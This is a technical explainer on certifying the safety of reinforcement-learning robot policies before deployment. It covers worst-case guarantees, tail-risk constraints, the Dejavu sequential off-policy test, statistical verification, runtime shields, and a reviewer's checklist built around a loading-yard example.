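A robust guarantee covers only the uncertainty set, but a policy can still behave robustly outside it. This experiment is evidence of that, as are the robotic finger that worked in conditions outside its training range and the car that handled tyre forces missing from its simulators.

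Zhou and colleagues suggest that training on misleading or confusing tasks made the model more persistent, so that it tried again after an error. This would explain the result, because the first tool call in their test always returns an error, and the model gets full credit if it then makes a correct call. A habit learned from one kind of problem can help with another if both require the same response, just as driving slowly helps with both an uncertain throttle and missing tyre forces.

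There is no such benefit when the new problem requires a different response. In Queeney and Benosman's experiments, randomizing a parameter other than the one that changed in the test raised the share of safe policies only from 51 to 55 percent. Persistence could even do harm in a task outside the benchmark. If a payment service completes a transfer but its confirmation times out, an agent that retries may pay twice. Before relying on this carry-over, engineers should add tests in which the agent ought to stop and check what has already happened.

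## Reading a worst-case guarantee before deployment

Suppose the site manager at the loading yard must decide whether to let the robot run. The engineers have provided a trained policy and a certificate stating that its expected number of falls is at most 0.05 per delivery. This limit holds only under four conditions, and even then it applies to an average.

### Four conditions

For a worst-case guarantee to ensure safety in deployment, the true transition kernel must lie in the uncertainty set. The state description must include everything that affects the next state, or the set must at least contain the next-state distributions that a hidden variable can produce. The cost must count the harm the manager cares about, because a limit on falls does not limit collisions with forklifts. The certified bound must also be correct for this policy.

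The last condition is easy to overlook because it causes little trouble when the values fit in a small table, where the robust Bellman update converges to the exact answer. Engineers usually can't calculate that answer when they use a neural network.

The guarantee holds even for a poor policy, provided that the engineers know its true worst case. But they have to search for that worst case, and a search that stops too early makes the policy look safer than it is. Suppose a policy causes 0.03 falls per delivery under most kernels in the set and 0.30 under one unusual combination of load and slope. If a learned adversary is too weak to find that combination, the engineers will report a worst case of 0.03.

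Existing proofs only partly cover the policies that engineers deploy. According to *Finite-Time Convergence of Single-Trajectory Chi-Square Robust Q-Learning With Linear Function Approximation* (2025), several earlier proofs assume a subroutine that evaluates the robust Bellman update almost exactly, and another method has a proof for the tabular case but only experiments for neural networks. The safety theorem for *SPiDR* applies to an exact solution of its penalized problem, but engineers deploy a network that approximates one. Many other methods enforce a cost limit by raising a penalty whenever the policy exceeds it. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) points out that, with a neural network, this doesn't guarantee that even the average cost stays within the limit.

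A certificate can include the search error as an explicit term. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (2026) describes a search for the scenario in which a controller has the greatest regret. Its theorem shows that the regret found falls short of the true maximum by at most the search error plus the error in estimating the best possible return. The theorem doesn't establish that any particular learning algorithm keeps the search error small, so engineers need separate evidence for that.

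### Averages and single runs

Even if all four conditions hold, a limit of 0.05 falls per delivery allows about 50 falls in 1,000 deliveries. A manager with 20 robots that each make ten deliveries a day could see ten falls a day within the certified limit.

An average also doesn't show how harm is spread across episodes. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* gives the example of a policy with a cost of 0 in 90 of 100 episodes and 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, within a limit of 25, but one episode in ten has a cost of four times the limit.

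A limit on the mean cost weakly limits how many runs can have a high cost. By Markov's inequality, which holds for any cost that is never negative, at most a fraction 1/k of runs can have a cost of k times the mean or more. If the mean is at most 25, no more than a quarter of runs can have a cost of 100 or more.

Designers who need stronger protection can limit single runs directly. A chance constraint caps the probability that a run exceeds its budget. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) defines it as

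$$\Pr\Big(\sum_{t}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\le d\Big)\;\ge\;1-\delta$$

where c is the cost of each step, d is the budget and δ is the share of runs that may exceed it. With d = 25 and δ = 0.05, the policy in the example fails, because 10 percent of its runs go over budget. Since the constraint depends on the whole run, a good policy may have to remember how much of the budget it has used.

A chance constraint doesn't limit how bad the remaining runs can be, but a limit on the conditional value at risk does, because it caps the average cost of the worst fraction of runs. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) uses such a limit in place of the usual limit on average cost. In the example, the worst tenth of runs has an average cost of 100, so the policy would fail a limit of 25.

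Some percentages on a certificate refer to repetitions of the whole learning process rather than to individual runs. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability, every policy selected during learning keeps its expected cost within the limit. If that probability is 99 percent, 99 in 100 repetitions of the learning process would select only policies whose expected cost is within the limit. A manager could easily misread this as a guarantee that 99 in 100 deliveries are safe.

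### The chance that the certificate is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a calculated risk is only the probability of a disaster if the argument behind the calculation is sound. Let D be the disaster and S the event that the argument is sound. The overall risk is then

$$P(D)=P(S)\,P(D\mid S)+\big(1-P(S)\big)\,P(D\mid \text{not }S)$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the probability of failure is at most 0.1 percent if the uncertainty set is right and 20 percent if it is wrong, and that the set has a 5 percent chance of being wrong. The overall probability of failure is then at most 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.2, or about 1.1 percent, which is 11 times the certified figure.

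| Improvement | Total probability of failure |
|---|---|
| None | 1.10% |
| Bound inside the set ten times tighter | 1.01% |
| Chance of a wrong set halved, to 2.5 percent | 0.60% |
| Failure probability under a wrong set halved, to 10 percent | 0.60% |

Proving a tenfold tighter bound barely changes the total, so the engineers should work on the uncertainty set or on limiting the damage if the set is wrong.

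Ord and colleagues note that accurate values for numbers like the 5 percent and the 20 percent are rarely available, but crude ones are enough to show when the calculated risk is no longer the main risk. The manager can also ask how unlikely a wrong set must be to keep the total risk below a chosen limit. For a limit of 0.5 percent, with the other numbers unchanged, the chance of a wrong set must be below about 2 percent. The manager then only has to judge whether the evidence for the set is that strong.

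A flaw in the argument could also mean that the true risk is lower than calculated, but Ord and colleagues argue that when the calculated risk is already close to zero, almost any other value is higher.

Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into theory, model and calculation. For the yard robot, the theory includes the Markov assumption, the model is the uncertainty set, and the calculation is the search for the worst case. They consider one in a thousand a reasonable estimate of the error rate even for simple calculations, so confidence in a certified risk far below 0.1 percent depends on whether anyone has checked the software.

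Small doubts about separate conditions add up. If each of the four conditions has an independent 95 percent chance of holding, the chance that all four hold is only 81 percent. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) reports the same effect in part of a written safety argument with seven elements, where 95 percent confidence in the whole required 99.3 percent confidence in each element.

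A second argument helps if it would fail for different reasons than the first. Suppose a separate test has a 10 percent chance of being flawed, independently of the set, and either argument alone would keep the risk at 0.1 percent. The probability that both are flawed is then 0.5 percent, and the total risk falls to about 0.2 percent. A second simulator that also leaves out ice would add little, because both arguments would fail for the same reason. Data from the real yard can catch errors that the simulators share.

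### Dejavu: testing a new policy on an old one's data

*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, November 2026) presents such a test, called Dejavu. It requires a baseline, which is a safe policy already running in the real environment. Engineers train a candidate replacement in simulation. Dejavu then estimates the candidate's expected cost from the baseline's recorded runs, before the candidate acts in the real environment. If the simulator is poor, the test needs more data, but its result is no less valid.

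The estimate uses importance weighting, which multiplies each recorded event by the candidate's probability of taking the same action, divided by the baseline's. Suppose the baseline in the loading yard picks the narrow route at random for 10 percent of deliveries, and the candidate would pick it for 30 percent. The records cover 10,000 deliveries, with 20 falls in 1,000 on the narrow route and 9 falls in 9,000 on the long one. Each fall on the narrow route counts as 0.3/0.1 = 3, and each fall on the long route as 0.7/0.9 = 0.78. The weighted total is 67, so the candidate's estimated rate is 0.0067 falls per delivery, compared with 0.0029 for the baseline.

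When a run has many actions, the weight at step t is the product of the ratios up to that point:

$$\rho_{0:t}=\prod_{i=0}^{t}\frac{\tilde\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}$$

where π is the baseline and π̃ the candidate. The transition kernel doesn't appear in the formula. Once the robot has taken an action, the probabilities of the next state are the same whichever policy chose it, so they cancel. Engineers therefore need no uncertainty set for this test.

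The weights can become extreme. If the candidate is 1.1 times as likely as the baseline to take each of 100 actions, the weight reaches nearly 14,000, so a single run can dominate the estimate. Dejavu caps the weights (at about 2.7 in the experiments). Tangri and Calliess also penalize candidates during training for moving far from the baseline.

The engineers don't know in advance how many runs they need. If they calculated an ordinary 95 percent interval after every batch and stopped at the first favourable one, they would approve unsafe policies more often than the stated error rate. Dejavu instead tracks the capital of an imaginary gambler who starts with 1 and bets on each run that the candidate's expected cost is below the limit. The capital grows after runs with a low weighted cost and shrinks after runs with a high one. Dejavu approves the candidate when the capital reaches 1/α. If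 the candidate's expected cost is at or above the limit, the bets are at best fair, and the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/α is at most α. This bound holds for any number of runs, so the engineers may check after each batch and stop as soon as the candidate passes.

Each software update requires another test, and each test adds to the total chance of error. At 1 percent per test, the bound on the total error reaches 100 percent after 100 tests. Dejavu fixes a lifetime error budget, 7.5 percent in the experiments, and releases half of it for the first baseline, a sixth for the next, then a twelfth and so on. The shares never total more than the budget, however long the sequence continues. When a candidate passes, its test's share carries over to the next test. When one fails, the next candidate can reuse the recorded runs.

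The experiments allowed a further 2.5 percent for the chance that the initial policy was unsafe. In total, the probability of ever deploying a policy whose expected cost exceeds the limit is at most 10 percent. Single runs of a safe policy can still exceed the limit.

### The benchmark

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on a running robot with a speed limit, a robot that must avoid 16 hazard zones, and a small grid with icy tiles. They simulated all three tasks and used a second simulator with different physics in place of the real environment. They deliberately made the training simulator too optimistic and repeated each experiment 20 times.

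| Method | How it changes the deployed policy | Cost limit | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO (constrained policy optimization) | Learns directly in the real environment | Often exceeded | Highest |
| Dejavu | Trains in simulation, then tests on the baseline's data | Met, within the lifetime budget | Highest of the safe methods |
| SPiDR | Trains in simulation and deploys without a test | Met | Lower than Dejavu |
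| HCPI (high-confidence policy improvement) | Learns from real data and tests on a fixed amount of it | Met | Barely improved |

Twenty repetitions are too few to check the 10 percent figure closely. Even if none of them produced an unsafe policy, the true rate could still be 14 percent.

Dejavu also needed a lot of data, using an average of 9.57 million steps from the stand-in for the real environment in the running task. At 50 steps a second, that would take a real robot more than two days of continuous running. SPiDR used no data from the stand-in, apart from trials to tune its penalty.

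Tangri and Calliess argue that SPiDR's guarantee covers the training procedure, not the individual policy in its actual environment, and that robust Markov decision processes similarly optimize against an assumed set. This argument is strong for neural networks but weaker for a small table, where the robust value is a calculated bound for the exact policy the robot will follow. But that calculation provides no evidence that the real yard is in the set, whereas Dejavu uses data from the yard itself.

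### What Dejavu assumes

A new robot may have no safe policy to start from. Engineers can begin with a slow, cautious policy and check it on its own runs, but Dejavu cannot make those first runs safe.

The baseline must also sometimes take the actions that the candidate prefers. If it never uses the narrow route, its records contain no evidence about that route. Capping the weights causes a milder form of the same problem. In the yard example, capping the weight of 3 at 2.7 lowers the estimated fall rate from 0.0067 to 0.0061, which makes the candidate look safer than it is.

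The proof assumes that no weight exceeds the cap. Tangri and Calliess check this with the average capped weight, which is 1 if the cap never applies. The averages were 0.80 for the running robot, 0.92 for the hazard zones and 0.98 for the icy grid, so the assumption did not hold exactly in any task. If the running robot's average were 0.80 at every step, their formula would allow the true cost to exceed the estimate by about 20, when the cost limit was only 5. The best evidence that these policies were safe therefore comes from separate runs in which Tangri and Calliess measured their costs directly.

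Each step's cost must have a known maximum. This is easy when a step in a hazard zone has a cost of 1, but harder when the cost is damage in dollars, because one accident could exceed anything on record.

The real environment must also stay the same, and the runs must be independent. Ten thousand summer deliveries provide no evidence about ice. Rain that lasts all day makes that day's runs depend on each other, so they provide less information than the same number of runs on separate days. Tangri and Calliess leave changing environments to future work.

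Robust planning can prepare an agent for winter before it arrives, if the engineers include icy conditions in the uncertainty set. It therefore complements Dejavu, and Tangri and Calliess suggest using robust training to produce the candidates that Dejavu tests.

### Statistical verification

Engineers can also test a policy on random scenarios instead of searching for the worst one. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, define a scenario as a starting state and a sequence of disturbances, such as sensor noise. They train a controller on some scenarios and then test it in simulation on new ones. If the controller breaks a safety rule, they add that scenario to the training set, retrain and restart the check. Once the controller passes, they enlarge the range of starting states and repeat the process.

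A pass gives 99 percent confidence that at most 1 percent of scenarios lead to a broken rule or a return below the promised minimum. The simplest such test needs 459 random scenarios without a failure, since 0.99⁴⁵⁹ is just under 0.01. Unlike a limit on expected cost, the result applies to single runs, but it still allows ten failures in 1,000.

Curcio and colleagues tested this on a pole hinged to a cart and on a four-rotor drone. They also trained comparison controllers with four versions of a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, all with domain randomization. These controllers' returns had levelled off in training, but all of them failed verification. Even on the smaller range of starting states, they broke a safety rule in 3 to 14 percent of the cart scenarios and 5 to 48 percent of the drone scenarios. Levelled-off returns are therefore poor evidence about the worst case. The new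 controllers passed verification and also worked on the real machines, including in the wind of a powerful fan.

The certificate covers only the simulator and the distribution of scenarios that the engineers chose. Drone controllers from the first stage of training passed verification for a small range of starting states but could not complete a course in a more accurate simulator. Controllers verified over a larger range transferred better, so the size of the range is a useful indicator of readiness.

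If engineers retest at the same 1 percent error level after every repair, an unsafe controller gets repeated chances to pass by luck. Dejavu's lifetime budget addresses this problem.

### Shields that check each action

A runtime shield checks every action a policy selects and replaces any that would break a safety rule. It can reduce the probability of failure given that the uncertainty set is wrong (20 percent in the illustration), but it doesn't make the set more accurate.

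Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, combine a shield with verification before deployment. Verification software cannot analyse the large networks that interpret images and instructions, so in their design the large network only sends a short list of bounded numbers to a small network, which also reads the safety sensors and chooses the action. The software looks for sensor readings at which the small network's actions satisfy the safety rules whatever numbers it receives. At those readings, a misunderstood instruction cannot make the robot break a rule. For one indoor robot, the software certified 79 percent of the possible inputs, allowing a small error rate, and the shield monitored the rest.

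In simulation, the robots broke no safety rules with the shield on, and the shield replaced at most about 1 percent of actions. Performance usually fell only slightly, but with one off-the-shelf controller the success rate fell from 80 to 68 percent. On a real wheeled robot, 28 percent of runs without the shield ended in a collision, compared with none of the 18 runs with it. The robot reached its goal in 61 percent of runs both with and without the shield. No collisions in 18 runs is still compatible with a true collision rate of 15 percent.

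Corsi and colleagues note that the guarantee requires calibrated sensors. If a distance sensor adds 20 centimetres to every reading, the shield lets the robot drive 20 centimetres too close to a wall.

Even an accurate sensor may miss the hazard. The indoor robot scanned the half circle in front of it with 11 beams. One metre away, the beams are about 30 centimetres apart, so a table leg could stand between two of them. At the edge of the loading dock, a level beam would meet nothing, so the drop would look like open floor. The method also excludes hazards that require interpretation, such as a glass too close to the edge of a table.

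In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) use labelled data to estimate how often the system misperceives its situation, and put a confidence interval around each error rate. Their shield allows only actions that meet a minimum probability of safety for every rate within the intervals. They assume that the dynamics are known. They also assume that the intervals contain the true error rates, which engineers again have to check. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the worst case to the dynamics and limits the probability of reaching a bad state under every adversary in a robust Markov decision process.

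### A deployment checklist

Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) warn in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* that safety evidence for one part of a robot doesn't carry over to another. For instance, a verified plan doesn't ensure safe contact with an object. A reviewer should therefore ask for separate evidence on each part.

Before deployment, the reviewer and the engineers should also agree on what would count against each condition. Safety engineers call a challenge to a claim or its evidence a "defeater" (*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, 2026). The last column of the checklist gives one observation for each condition. If it occurs, no one should rely on the guarantee until the condition is repaired.

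| Condition | Evidence to ask for | Observation that withdraws the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| The set contains the true kernel | A radius based on real data or physical limits, including for rarely used actions | A transition that the set rules out, or a fall rate clearly above its maximum |
| The state description is adequate | Logs in which earlier events don't help predict the next state | Falls that cluster on certain days |
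| Reward and cost count the harm | A list of harms from staff and incident reports, each with a matching cost | An injury or complaint in a run with a recorded cost of zero |
| The number is correct for this policy | An exact calculation, or searches by several separately trained adversaries | A kernel in the set under which the frozen policy does worse than certified |
| The policy pursues the intended goal | Tests in which the intended goal and likely proxy goals require different actions | Competent behaviour that leads to the wrong place |
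| Single runs are acceptable | The distribution of costs over runs, or a limit on the worst fraction | More runs over budget than the stated share allows |
| Test data still describe the site | Dates and conditions for all data, and the share of weights above the cap | A new season, floor, load or software version that the data don't cover |
| The shield can detect the hazard | Regular checks of each sensor against known distances and real obstacles | Two sensors that disagree, or a near miss that the shield ignored |

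The thresholds should be specific numbers. On the narrow route in the loading yard, the highest fall probability in the set is 0.07. At that rate, the chance of 12 or more falls in 100 independent runs is just under 5 percent, so 12 falls would be good evidence that the set is wrong. A manager who checks the count after every run needs a threshold that allows for repeated checks, such as one from the betting method. If a single fall could injure someone, the engineers should track a harmless warning sign instead of waiting for 12 falls, such as a wheel slipping near the edge.
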